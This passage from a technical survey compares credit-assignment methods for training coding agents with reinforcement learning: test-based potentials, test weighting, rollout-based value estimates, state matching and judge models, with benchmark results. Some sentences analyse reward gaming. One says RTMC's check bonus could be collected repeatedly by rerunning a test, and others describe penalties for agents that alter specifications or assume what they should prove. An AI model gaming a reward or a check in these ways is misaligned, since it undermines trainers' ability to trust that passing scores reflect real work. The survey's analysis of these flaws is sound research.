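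Increasing either weight raised scores at first and then lowered them, and the drop was sharper when the verification weight was too large.

In a second experiment, a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, had to write whole packages from a specification. SWE-MILE scored 54.7 on one benchmark and 33.1 on another, compared with 51.3 and 28.0 for GRPO. The projects have hundreds or thousands of tests, so one more passing test would barely change the share that pass. SWE-MILE instead credits 0.1 for each additional passing test and counts at most three tests gained or six lost in any single step. Because of this limit, nine new passing tests earn 0.9 if they come from three equal edits, but only 0.3 if they come from one.

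These results come from one team, which also ran all the baselines. Using the same data and settings for every method makes the comparison fairer, but the team reconstructed two of the competing methods from their papers because no code was available. It reported the best checkpoint of each run rather than the last, which tends to raise every method's score. The 9B model is far weaker than the best current coding agents, and a model that already tests its own edits carefully might gain less.

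The changes in potential add up to the final potential, so SWE-MILE gives partial credit for unfinished repairs as well as showing which step made the progress. The ablations also leave out a version that gives the final potential to the whole episode without dividing it among steps, which would have separated these two effects.

### Edits that make the tests worse

Some good edits temporarily break tests. Suppose an agent renames a function that 40 of the 100 pass-to-pass tests depend on, and updates its callers in a later edit. The first edit lowers the verification potential to −0.1 − 0.2 = −0.3 and receives a penalty of 0.06. If the second edit completes the repair, it receives a reward of 0.26. Even if the two edits are ten steps apart, backward credit reduces the first edit's penalty to 0.04. This penalty hardly matters when the episode succeeds on a task of medium difficulty, where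 the outcome advantage is 0.67.

A half-finished edit can look even worse. Suppose the agent adds an import for a function it hasn't written yet, so none of the 104 tests can load. The potential drops to −0.6, the lowest possible value, although the code may need only one short function to work. The agent loses 0.12 for the edit. Writing the missing function then earns it 0.32, more than twice what step 7 earned in the example, even if the function was the easier part of the job. A flaky test, which fails at random, can cause similar but smaller swings.

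The penalty has the most influence on easy tasks. If 15 of 16 episodes succeed, each success has an outcome advantage of only 0.067. If one edit in a successful episode stops every test from loading and another completes the repair ten steps later, the first has a credit of about −0.10. Its total advantage is then −0.03, so training discourages it even though the episode succeeded. Over time, this could favour agents that keep the code runnable after every edit, which is often a good habit, but it could also discourage large restructurings.

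For whole packages, Cui and colleagues save time by grouping consecutive edits that change the same files. The system runs the tests only after the last edit in the group and divides the change in potential equally among them. This also removes the penalty for a temporary break within the group. It wouldn't help with the renamed function if the agent had to update callers in other files.

A correct repair may also be in files that the reference patch didn't change. The verification potential still gives it full credit, because the tests check behaviour rather than the location of the change, but the navigation potential may give it none. The agent directly loses at most 0.05, a quarter of the most it can earn from test results, but it also earns navigation credit for opening reference files it doesn't need. A team that objects to this bias can drop the navigation potential, though doing so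 lowered scores by 1.8 points on Verified and 1.3 on Pro in the ablations.

A much more common limitation is that most tasks in SWE-bench have only one fail-to-pass test, so p can only be 0 or 1. An agent that makes four necessary edits on such a task gets no direct credit for progress until the last one. The probes can identify the edit that completed the repair and any edits that caused regressions, but not the earlier edits that made the repair possible. When a task has several tests, SWE-MILE weights them equally, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so fixing a trivial case can earn as much reward as fixing the central one.

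### Weighting the tests and choosing when to score

In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address the weighting problem and score intermediate states less often. They first tried the simplest dense reward, the share of all tests that the final patch passes, but training soon collapsed. Among patches that changed any test results, the average penalty for regressions was 3.71 times the average reward for progress. More than half of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged, so the agent had little reason to risk an edit.

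CodeLift recalculates the test weights for each group of eight episodes on a task. Tests that pass and fail on exactly the same final patches form one test group, and patches with identical test results form one patch group. A test group's weight is proportional to the share of patch groups that fail it. A test that every patch passes therefore gets no weight, and a hundred tests that pass and fail on the same patches count as one.

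Suppose the final patches in the example fall into three groups: complete repairs, patches submitted after step 5, and patches that change no test results. The 95 pass-to-pass tests that nobody breaks drop out. The two fail-to-pass tests fixed at step 5 get a combined weight of 0.25, the other two get 0.5, and the five pass-to-pass tests broken at step 5 get 0.25. The scoring rules then give quite different values:

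| Scoring rule | No change | After step 5 | Complete repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tests passing | 0.96 | 0.93 | 1 |
| CodeLift | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| SWE-MILE's verification potential | 0 | 0.375 | 1 |

The plain pass rate ranks the half-finished repair below doing nothing, CodeLift ranks the two equally, and SWE-MILE ranks the repair higher, even though all three use the same test results. Whether step 5 counts as progress therefore depends on how the designers weigh a new fix against a regression.

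CodeLift uses the hidden tests to score an intermediate state, but only when the agent has run tests itself, because an agent that tests its work has presumably reached a sensible stopping point. This avoids penalising most half-finished edits, since an agent is less likely to run the test suite between adding an import and writing the function. But the method depends on the agent's testing habits. In the example, the agent runs a script to reproduce the bug but never runs a test suite, so CodeLift would give every step the same advantage.

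CodeLift gives each stretch of steps between two changes in the test results an advantage equal to the score at the end of the stretch minus the average final score of the other episodes. SWE-MILE rewards the change instead. If the score falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while the other episodes average 0.3, CodeLift gives the steps that caused the fall an advantage of +0.2, so training still reinforces them, though less than the steps before them, which get +0.5.

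Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and separated the effect of the weights from that of intermediate scoring. The scores are percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt:

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro (Python tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 34.63 | 16.54 |
| Weighted tests, final patch only | 35.83 | 19.88 |
| Weighted tests and intermediate scoring | 38.30 | 20.16 |

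Intermediate scoring added 2.5 points on Verified but only 0.3 on Pro. With a simpler score, the harmonic mean of the two pass rates, it added 1.1 points on Verified and 2.4 on Pro. All four gains are smaller than the 4.4 and 4.6 points from SWE-MILE's credits, but the models and training tasks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Much of CodeLift's gain on Pro came from better partial credit for the final patch, which doesn't involve scoring individual steps. This makes the comparison missing from SWE-MILE's ablations more important.

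CodeLift can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails. On average, 75.1 percent of its groups produced a training signal, compared with 47.9 percent with a pass-or-fail reward. Intermediate scoring required testing only 2.35 additional patches per episode, while SWE-MILE used about four probes per episode on bug repair.

### Penalising code that fails to run

Checking only whether the agent's code runs takes far fewer resources. Song, Li and colleagues (2025) used this check in *CodeDance* to train a 7B vision-language model that answers questions about images by writing short programs, for example to crop a picture or count objects. Each step whose program fails gets −0.5. The step before it gets a fifth of that, −0.1, and the one before that −0.02. The system then normalises these values over the batch and adds them to the advantage from the final answer.

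Removing the penalty made failed executions considerably more common but lowered average accuracy only from 68.1 to 67.5 percent. The penalty had taught the model to write code that runs, which is easier than writing code that helps it answer correctly.

The check is less suitable for repairing software, where a step is often meant to make a command fail. In the example, step 4 runs a script that reproduces the error from the bug report. A penalty for failed execution would discourage the agent from collecting this useful evidence, while an edit to the wrong function might run without errors and avoid the penalty. The penalty makes more sense for malformed tool calls, since an agent never needs to make them.

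### Checking finished stages

A training system could divide a long task into stages and check each one when the agent considers it finished, instead of checking after each edit. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) built a benchmark with this structure in *Multi-step SWE*. It has 69 tasks with 5 to 15 stages each, which they call "steps". Each stage is a request with a time budget of two to four hours, such as upgrading an interpreter from Lua 5.3 to Lua 5.4. The agent continues from the code it wrote in the previous stages.

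Each stage has a hidden verifier that runs on a copy of the agent's files and returns pass or fail. Most verifiers also test what earlier stages established. Later stages still get a score if an earlier one fails. To pass a stage that involves making a program faster, the agent must keep the output correct and speed the program up more than a reference solution does.

This arrangement handles restructuring better than a probe after each edit. An agent can leave the code broken for an hour without penalty, provided it works when the stage ends. The verifiers also allow for changing requirements. For example, Lua 5.3 introduced integers as a separate kind of number, which alters some numerical results, so the verifier for that stage checks for the new results. A fixed set of pass-to-pass tests would count the same change as a regression.

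Multi-step SWE is a benchmark, and Zeng and colleagues didn't train on it. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5.5, completed every stage of a task in only 18.5 percent of attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Models often passed individual stages, so stage rewards would provide a signal where a reward for the whole task would mostly be zero. Preparing the tasks takes work, because each stage needs its own instructions, verifier and reference solution. A stage may also contain hundreds of agent steps, and the training system would still have to assign credit among them.

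### Feedback from a proof checker

Tests check a program on selected inputs, while a program verifier such as Dafny tries to prove that the program meets a formal specification for every input. The verifier breaks the proof into obligations, for example that an array index never goes out of range or that a loop ends. It reports the ones it couldn't prove, so after a failed attempt an agent can see which obligations remain.

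*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent access to such a verifier for up to 20 steps. After each check, the agent sees which obligations failed, along with their type and location. However, it receives only one reward per episode, based on its best submission. In SWE-MILE, by contrast, the agent never sees the hidden test results, which affect the rewards for individual steps.

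The reward gives partial credit for incomplete proofs. For each category of obligation, the system calculates the share proved, and then takes a weighted average Ω across the categories. When the agent writes both code and proof, obligations about the program's final result have a weight of 1 and those about safe array access 0.5. If a program must meet two obligations of the first kind and four of the second, and only one of the first kind fails, then

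Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67

A complete proof adds 2. A submission that alters the specification loses 1 and can't receive the bonus. A submission that assumes what it should prove loses 3. The system counts the required obligations before the episode begins, so the agent can't improve its score by adding trivial ones.

On DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs, training with partial credit raised the share of held-out programs that the agent could write and prove from 66.1 to 93.5 percent. The same training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0 percent. When the agent only had to prove existing code, the two rewards produced similar results, at 76.7 and 75.2 percent. The large difference on the harder task shows that partial credit can help a lot without any reward for individual steps, at least when the agent gets detailed feedback as it works.

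Ma and colleagues also tried a combined task based on SWE-bench, in which the agent had to repair a repository and prove the required behaviour in a separate, simplified program. The repair reward, which resembled SWE-MILE's verification potential, was the share of failing tests fixed minus the share of passing tests broken, plus a bonus for a complete repair. The share of held-out issues resolved rose from 59.6 to 72.5 percent when a second model helped with the proofs. Without that model, it went from 62.4 to 68.8 percent, with no statistically clear trend during training. They did not compare this reward with a pass-or-fail reward for the repairs.

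A training system could run the proof checker after each edit and reward the change in Ω, as SWE-MILE does with tests. This would distinguish many more levels of progress than a single fail-to-pass test. But it requires a formal specification, which ordinary repositories don't have. A program that doesn't compile would also still score zero, no matter how close it was to working.

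## Estimating a step's value from how episodes end

Test results don't change when an agent reads a file or reproduces a bug, so probes can't measure how much such steps help. A more general measure is whether a step made success more likely. The value of a state, V(s), is the probability that the current model will pass the final tests if it continues from s. The state includes both the sandbox and the agent's context, because an agent that has read the right file has a better chance than one that hasn't. The advantage of step t is the change in value:

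A_t = V(s_t) − V(s_(t−1))

where s_t is the state after the step. The standard definition compares the expected reward after an action with the average over all the actions the model might have taken. Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, show that the two agree when the only reward comes at the end.

Suppose the model in the eight-step example starts with an even chance of success. The other values in this table are also invented:

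| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search that lists A and B | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 2. Read an irrelevant file | 0.56 | 0 |
| 3. Read A | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| 4. Reproduce the bug | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| 5. First edit | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 6. Read B | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 7. Second edit | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 8. Submit | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The useless step gets no credit, and reproducing the bug gets as much as the first edit. If the agent instead submits after step 5, the episode fails, but the first five steps keep their credit and the submission gets −0.80.

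*RTPO* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses these quantities to explain why a shared advantage is misleading. At any step, the shared advantage is the sum of the progress made before the step, the step's own advantage, and the luck of what follows. For step 2, where the agent read the irrelevant file, these are 0.06, 0 and 0.44. They add up to 0.50, the final result minus the chance of success at the start.

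A state's value depends on the model as well as the repository. A state one short edit away from a repair has a low value if the model never finds that edit, and the value rises once training teaches the model to find it, so estimates go out of date as training proceeds. PPO uses a learned critic to predict values, but a training system can also estimate them from whether episodes pass or fail, without a second model.

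### Continuing many times from the same state

The direct method is to save a state, let the model continue from it n times, and count the successes. This is a Monte Carlo estimate:

estimated V(s) = successes / n

standard error = √( V(s) · (1 − V(s)) / n )

With 8 continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18, which is larger than any advantage in the table. Comparing two states adds the noise of both estimates. If a step raises the chance of success from 50 to 60 percent, 8 continuations from each state will make it look harmful about a quarter of the time. For a difference of 10 points to equal two standard errors, the system needs about 200 continuations from each state.

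Training averages over many steps, so single estimates don't have to be that precise. But continuations take a lot of computing, and they must reduce noise more than additional episodes would with the same amount. An average episode in the training run that Cui and colleagues timed had 47 steps. A continuation from a random step is about half as long as a full episode, so running 8 continuations from each of the 47 steps takes as much computing as about 190 full episodes. At the speeds in that run, scoring one episode this way would take about 20 hours of combined running time. Running 15 continuations from every step of all 16 episodes in a group would require more than 11,000 continuations for a single task.

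### Continuing from a few chosen steps

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation by examining at most four steps per episode, with one continuation each. It chooses steps where the model's next action was uncertain, and favours edits and shell commands over file reads. At each chosen step, the system restores the sandbox, has the model take a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The step's advantage is the original episode's result minus the alternative's. All other steps keep the usual outcome advantage.

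The advantage of a chosen step can only be −1, 0 or 1, so it is very noisy. If the original action leads to success 60 percent of the time and the alternative 50 percent, the advantage is 1 in 30 percent of cases, −1 in 20 percent and 0 in the rest. A chosen step in a failed episode can't get a positive advantage. If step 3 were chosen in the episode that ended too early, reading A would get 0 at best, which is still better than the penalty from an outcome reward.

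The method nevertheless worked well in an experiment on coding tasks, where a few well-placed continuations improved the model more than spending the same running time on additional complete episodes. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B with the method on 24,000 episodes, and it solved 41.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4 percent after GRPO on the same number of episodes. The continuations raised GPU time from 188 to 321 hours. Given the same running time on the same machine, GRPO completed 37,824 episodes but still reached only 36.7 percent.

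The extra continuations could also have helped simply by finding more successful episodes to learn from. To test this, Li and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train a version that replaced the original episode with the alternative whenever the alternative did better. In shorter runs with equal compute, plain GRPO scored 33.3 percent, this version scored 34.4, and the version that used the alternatives to assign credit scored 36.2, so most of the gain came from credit assignment.

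Most of the benefit also came from the first few continuations. In full-length runs, examining one step per episode added 2.2 points, four added 5.3, and sixteen added 5.6. But the method depends on restoring sandboxes with little overhead. In a single short run at each overhead level, doubling the overhead of restoring and replaying lowered the score from 36.2 to 34.8 percent, and quadrupling it lowered the score to 33.2, slightly below GRPO's 33.4.

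### Growing a tree of episodes

Li and colleagues use the alternatives only to help score the original episode, whereas tree-shaped sampling also trains on the branches. In *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) first run M complete episodes and then start N continuations from random steps of each. This gives M(N + 1) final results for about as much computation as M(1 + N/2) full episodes, since each continuation reuses the beginning of an existing one. With M = 4 and N = 6, the system gets 28 results for about the computation of 16 full episodes.

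The system then computes a GRPO advantage for each of the 28 final results and works backwards through the tree. A step just before a fork gets a weighted average of the credit on the branches below it, with weights that depend on how likely the model was to take each branch. Steps between two forks have the same credit, so an episode of 47 steps with six forks has at most seven different values.

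This credit also includes the agent's earlier progress, because the results below a step are compared with the whole group rather than with the state just before the step. With the values in the table, before dividing by the standard deviation, step 2 would get 0.06 for following a good search, and submitting would get 0.50. Subtracting the value of the preceding state would remove this effect but add the noise of a second estimate.

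Most of the evidence for tree sampling comes from outside coding. Zou and colleagues report a gain of 4.97 points over GRPO on deep research, where an agent answers questions by searching through many documents. They also changed how the model learns from the credit, so the tree may account for only part of the gain. *CARL* (2025) notes that earlier methods such as TreeRPO and TreeRL used mathematical reasoning, where a branch needs only the text written so far, not a copy of a sandbox.

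### Matching states across episodes

Episodes on the same task sometimes pass through the same state by chance. The training system can then compare what the agents did there without running anything extra. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced a method of this kind, known as GiGPO. It collects all the steps in a group of episodes that began in exactly the same state and gives each one

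step advantage = discounted final result − average discounted result of all steps from that state

The system adds this estimate of the step's value to the episode's usual advantage. Suppose three actions start from the same page of search results in an online shop. One agent opens the wrong product, returns to the results and then opens the right one. Another goes to the next page and never finds the right product. Opening the right product gets the most credit, opening the wrong one gets a little less because success came later, and going to the next page gets the least.

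Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on shopping tasks like this and on ALFWorld, the game about household chores. In ALFWorld, over 65 percent of states occurred more than once. Matching states took about half a second of a six-minute training iteration. If no states match, the method becomes ordinary GRPO.

Two agents rarely reach the same repository state. Even if they fix the same bug, they will probably choose different variable names or add a different comment, so their files will differ. They will also have read different files and seen different output. Cui and colleagues therefore defined a much coarser state to use GiGPO as a baseline for SWE-MILE. It consists of how many fail-to-pass and how many pass-to-pass tests pass, which relevant files have appeared in searches, and which of them the agent has read.

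This produces more matches, but some are misleading. In the example, reproducing the bug changes none of the four items, so steps 4 and 5 start from the same state under this definition, even though the agent knows more at step 5. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) makes the general objection that grouping by repeated states can compare decisions with different prior progress. Counting tests also treats an agent that has fixed the two easy tests as equal to one that has fixed the two hard tests.

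GiGPO's advantage over GRPO was large in the game and the shop but almost disappeared in coding. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved. The first two rows are Feng and colleagues' results with a 7B model, and the last two are Cui and colleagues' results with a 9B model.

| Benchmark | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household game) | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 66.1 | 75.2 |
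| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 58.2 | 58.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 33.9 | 34.7 |

Cui and colleagues also tested GraphGPO, from *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026). GraphGPO merges all the episodes on a task into one graph, with states as points and actions as connections, and credits an action for shortening the distance to a successful end state. With the same coarse states, it scored 59.9 percent on Verified and 35.1 percent on Pro. But a short distance doesn't mean a high chance of success. A state from which one agent in ten succeeded in three steps counts as closer than one from which nine in ten succeeded in five.

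GiGPO and GraphGPO shortened episodes on Verified to averages of 93.5 and 91.4 steps, compared with 113.5 for GRPO, so the step credit had some effect. But both needed the same hidden test runs as SWE-MILE to identify states, which removes their main attraction, and SWE-MILE scored 63.8 percent. Cui and colleagues built these versions of the two methods themselves, and a better definition of a state might have improved their results.

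*RTMC* (Wang, Zheng and Xu, 2026) defines an agent's state in a coding task without requiring test runs. It gives every action a short label based on its effect, so reading a file with a dedicated tool counts as the same action as reading it with a shell command. It rounds the lines an agent has read to blocks of 100, but labels each edit with a code computed from the changed text. The state summarises all the actions so far, so agents that explore in similar ways can have matching states, but their states tend to differ once they make different edits.

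Wang and colleagues estimate an action's value in a given state as the average result of the episodes that took it there. They then subtract the average result of all episodes that reached that state to get the action's advantage. In their example, one of four episodes starts with an action that leads to failure. The other three start with a different action, and two of them succeed. Without discounting, the second action has a value of 2/3 and the starting state a value of 1/2, so the action's advantage is +0.17. The failed episode among these three also gets +0.17 for this action, then −0.17 and −0.50 for its next two decisions. Unlike the single alternatives of Li and colleagues, this method can reward a good step in a failed episode.

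Many states occur in only one episode. The average result for the action then equals the average for the state, so the advantage would be zero. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues blend the state's value with the success rate of the whole group, as if two more episodes with average results had visited the state. For a state with one visit, the advantage becomes two thirds of the difference between the episode's result and the group's success rate, which is a weaker version of the ordinary outcome advantage.

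An agent trained with RTMC solved 52.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, 3.2 points more than one trained with GRPO. Not all of the gain came from matching states, because RTMC also adds 0.05 to the reward when an agent runs a check after changing code. This bonus offsets discounting, which would otherwise penalise an agent for testing its work before submitting. Wang and colleagues describe the bonus as potential-based shaping, but it doesn't cancel over an episode, and under their formula an agent could collect it repeatedly by running the same test.

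### Taking differences between successive estimates

GiGPO compares the result of a single episode with an average, so luck later in the episode still affects a step's credit. If two agents reach the same state by different steps, and one then succeeds while the other fails, GiGPO gives the two steps different credit. Yao and colleagues avoid this by estimating a value for every state in a merged graph and crediting each step with how much the value changes from the state before it to the state after it. They start from the final results and repeatedly set each state's value to the discounted average of the values of the states that followed it. They prove that, if the values are exact, this credit is at least as accurate as that of GiGPO or GRPO. With only a few episodes, the values are far from exact, and the method has the same difficulty recognising when two repository states are equivalent.

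Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take differences too, but their values don't come from how episodes end. They train search agents on questions with known answers. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the initial model reads everything the agent has seen so far, and the system measures how probable that model finds the correct answer. Let d_k be the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens after k tool calls, plus a small constant. It falls as the answer becomes easier to predict. Then

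value after k calls = log( d_0 / d_k )

credit for call k + 1 = log( d_k / d_(k+1) )

A call that halves d gets a credit of 0.69, whether d was large or small. Reducing d from 0.2 to 0.1 therefore gets 0.69, while reducing it from 5.1 to 5.0 gets only 0.02. The credits add up to the final value, so redundant searches don't increase the total. A search often returns only links, and the useful text appears when the agent opens one, so the system also averages each call's credit with that of the next few calls. It then combines the result with the ordinary outcome advantage.

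On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, training with TRACE raised a 4B model's score from 7.2 to 35.6 percent and a 30B model's from 8.4 to 42.6 percent. These figures compare the models before and after training, so they include the effect of the outcome reward.

*AgentOPSD* (Li, 2026) instead tracks an estimated chance of success through the episode. The estimate starts at the group's success rate and rises when the agent takes an action that the model would have found more probable with a written hint about the task. If the estimate starts at 0.5, one such action might raise it to 0.73 and a second, equally strong one to 0.88, so later evidence counts for less. The system uses these changes to strengthen or weaken the outcome advantage, but never reverses its sign. In ALFWorld, a 7B model reached 89.1 percent, compared with 81.2 for GRPO.

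TRACE would be harder to apply to coding because a bug can have many correct repairs, while a search question usually has one short answer. A training system could measure how probable the human-written fix becomes, but that would favour agents heading for the same fix. An agent that correctly repairs the bug in a different function could lose credit for the steps that lead to its solution.

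## Models that judge each step

A second language model can read a step and score it. This is faster than repeated continuations, which take a lot of computing, and the model can also score steps that probes can't, such as reading a file or forming a hypothesis. A programmer looking at the eight-step example could tell without running anything that step 2 was wasted and step 4 was useful, and a capable model may be able to as well. But when no test can score a step, developers can't use one to check the model's score, so they have to evaluate these judges indirectly, mostly by whether agents do better with them.

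### Scoring candidate actions

In *SWE-Shepherd*, Dihan and Khan (2026) trained a language model to score one action at a time. The model reads the problem statement, the recent history and a proposed action, then predicts how useful the action is on a scale from 0 to 1. To get training data, they ran an agent on SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset and used simple rules to label over 15,000 steps. The rules favoured steps that ran successfully, opened a relevant file, edited the right file or did well on tests, and marked down repetition. Each label also included a discounted share of the rewards for later steps, much like SWE-MILE's backward credit.

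Dihan and Khan used the scores to choose actions, not for reinforcement learning. The agent proposed several actions at each step, and the harness ran the one with the highest score. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 51 with the scorer and 57 without it. With the scorer, the agent took an average of 12.2 steps instead of 15.2, but the cost per task rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. The six-task difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the scorer helped the agent solve more tasks.

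The average score was 0.489 on tasks the agent solved and 0.482 on those it didn't, so the scores had almost no relation to success. The labels are probably the cause, because the rules reward an agent for opening the right file, editing it and running the tests, even if it doesn't understand the bug.

### Interrupting the agent

A judge can also give advice while the agent works. *When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-PRM, in which a strong proprietary model reads the episode so far, looks for common kinds of error, and writes feedback that enters the agent's context. The method needs no training labels. It raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 40.0 to 50.6 percent.

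Part of the gain may come from the judge's programming ability. A stronger model that reads the agent's work can point out a bad step and also suggest a better repair, and the overall result doesn't separate the effects of the two.

*FLARE* (2026) uses a fixed list of error types for a similar purpose, including misunderstanding the requirements, drifting into unrelated refactoring and forgetting an earlier constraint. A judge model assigns these types to steps as the agent works, and its diagnosis guides a repair that starts from a saved checkpoint. Developers can check a named error more easily than a bare score because they can look at the step and see whether the description fits.

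### Rubrics for a particular task

General rules can't specify which function the agent should have read. A rubric, a list of weighted criteria, can do this if a model writes a new one for each task. In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write rubrics and another to apply them. A rubric may name the relevant files, describe the kind of edit the repair needs, and ask for a sensible order of work and a reasonable number of steps. The second model reads the rubric and a finished episode and produces a score:

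score = w_1 · q_1 + w_2 · q_2 + … + w_K · q_K

where q_k, between 0 and 1, measures how well the episode meets criterion k, and w_k is the criterion's weight.

The labels for this judge are preferences between two episodes. In some pairs, one episode passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible, and a separate model, MiniMax 2.5, preferred the one that followed the rubric better. Training minimises

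−log σ( score of the preferred episode − score of the other )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred episode's lead grows.

Han and colleagues call this a process reward model, but in reinforcement learning it scores only complete episodes. The reward is γ · (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + (1 − γ) · score, with γ between 0.5 and 1. If γ is 0.7, a failed episode earns at most 0.3 and a successful one at least 0.7. Adding the rubric score raised the 30B model's result on SWE-bench Verified from 61.1 to 63.5 percent and the 4B model's from 36.2 to 38.9 percent. It also reduced the tokens used per task by about a tenth.

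The judge scores single steps only after training, when it helps the finished agent choose actions. It reads the episode so far with a candidate action added, and the harness runs the candidate with the highest score. With this guidance, the 30B agent solved 71.2 percent of tasks, compared with 69.9 percent when it ran several complete episodes in parallel, which took about three times as many sandbox executions. The 4B agent gained only 1.8 percentage points from the guidance. SWE-Shepherd chooses actions in the same way but with worse results, so the improvement over it probably comes partly from task-specific criteria and labels based on test results, though the agents also differ.

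During training, a judge can use the human-written patch, which isn't available when the agent is in use. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), Cui and colleagues extract from this patch an outline of the facts an agent needs to discover and the main stages of the repair. Several models then evaluate candidate episodes against the outline. The system uses their judgments to assemble episodes for the agent to imitate, rather than as rewards. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate by up to 10.8 points and lowered the cost per task by about 15 percent. Like SWE-MILE's navigation potential, the outline may undervalue steps towards a different repair.

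### Judges that run code

A judge that only reads the transcript can miss mistakes that leave no trace in it. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in agents that analyse data. In one of their examples, an agent writes code to draw a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a map. The program reports that it has saved the image, but the zone is missing from it. They call this a silent error because the code runs without an exception but the result is wrong.

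Existing judges also made the opposite mistake. An agent that hasn't seen a data file may guess a column name, get an error and then look up the right name. Judges often gave the failed guess a very low score, even in episodes that ended with a correct answer.

Qiu and colleagues built a judge, DataPRM, that can run its own code. It reads the task, the history and the current step, then writes programs to inspect the data or the agent's output. It can also ask other models about documents and images. After a few rounds, it returns a short explanation and one of three scores:

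- 1 for a sound step that advances the solution
- 0.5 for a correctable mistake that produces useful feedback, such as a wrong file path
- 0 for an error from which the episode can't recover

The explanation and score become part of the input when DataPRM judges the next step. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, labelled all of the training examples, which number more than 7,000, using error categories that human experts had checked. Its labels agreed with those of human experts on 86 of 100 spot checks.

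The table shows how often different judges picked a correct answer from 16 attempts by the same agent on DABStep, a data analysis benchmark.

| Judge | Correct picks (percent) |
|---|---|
| A 72B process reward model for mathematics | 29.11 |
| Most common answer, no judge | 38.00 |
| DataPRM, reading only | 38.89 |
| DataPRM, running code, without the middle score | 39.77 |
| DataPRM, complete | 40.89 |

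Running code added 0.9 points, and the middle score added another 1.1. These gains are modest, given that Qiu and colleagues describe interaction with the environment as critical. The mathematics model did far worse than a simple vote, which suggests that a judge of written reasoning should be checked before it is reused for agents.

When Qiu and colleagues used DataPRM in reinforcement learning, half the reward came from the final result and half from the average step score. The agent did better than one trained on outcomes alone. But the average applies to the whole episode, so individual steps still don't get separate credit.

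In a repository, a silent error might be an edit that passes the existing tests but mishandles an empty input. A judge with its own copy of the sandbox could write a test for that case, but it would first need the agent's current files. DataPRM rebuilds them by rerunning all the agent's earlier code. *AdaPRA* (2026) found this infeasible for agents that train models for hours, so it gave the judge a directory linked to the agent's live files instead. In that setup, most of DataPRM's zero scores were for faults such as a script that failed to run or a missing file, many of which the agent could have noticed itself.

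### Predicting the result of an unfinished episode

A judge can also estimate how well an episode is going without deciding which steps were good. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) introduced Contextual Early Reward (CER), which predicts the final test result from the first part of an episode. They distinguish it from a process reward model, which evaluates a single action. CER tries to predict V, the value of the state the agent has reached.

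CER doesn't run any continuations to estimate V. A judge model reads the steps so far, including the tool output and the current changes to the code, and scores them against a rubric:

s = (w_1 · r_1 + w_2 · r_2 + … + w_K · r_K) / (w_1 + w_2 + … + w_K)

where r_k is the score for criterion k, scaled to between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight. The judge has to cite evidence from the episode for each criterion.

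Suppose a rubric scores the agent in the eight-step example on reproducing the bug (weight 1), reading both relevant files (weight 3) and checking its edit (weight 2). After step 5, the agent has reproduced the bug and read one of the two files but has not checked its edit, so its score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 6 = 0.42. An agent that had only read both files would score 0.50. With equal weights, the first agent would score higher, at 0.50 against 0.33.

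For training, CER builds its rubrics from earlier attempts at the same tasks, whose test results are known. A strong model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares successful and failed attempts and writes the criteria. The system keeps a rubric only if it ranks the attempts more accurately than the previous version, and then searches for the criteria weights that best match the test results. On success-failure pairs the search hadn't used, the new weights raised the share ranked correctly from 66.4 to 72.9 percent. These pairs came from the same attempts as the pairs the search used, so the figure is probably too high for new attempts.

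The criteria can be very specific. One criterion, for a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, is whether the agent found that a function fills part of a matrix with ones. This lets the judge recognise a correct hypothesis before the agent has edited anything. Exploration and diagnosis make up about 22 percent of the rubrics' total weight, and most of the rest is for edits and checks.

CER's scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. Training compares unfinished episodes of the same task and subtracts their average score, so if the judge is too generous by the same amount b each time, b cancels:

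s_i − average of s = (V_i + b) − (average of V + b) = V_i − average of V

True values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 both give advantages of −0.2, 0 and 0.2. An agent that only has to choose which unfinished episode to continue just needs the scores to be in the right order, but training needs more than that. Scores of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.80 also rank the three correctly, but they give the second an advantage of −0.10 instead of 0, so training discourages it.

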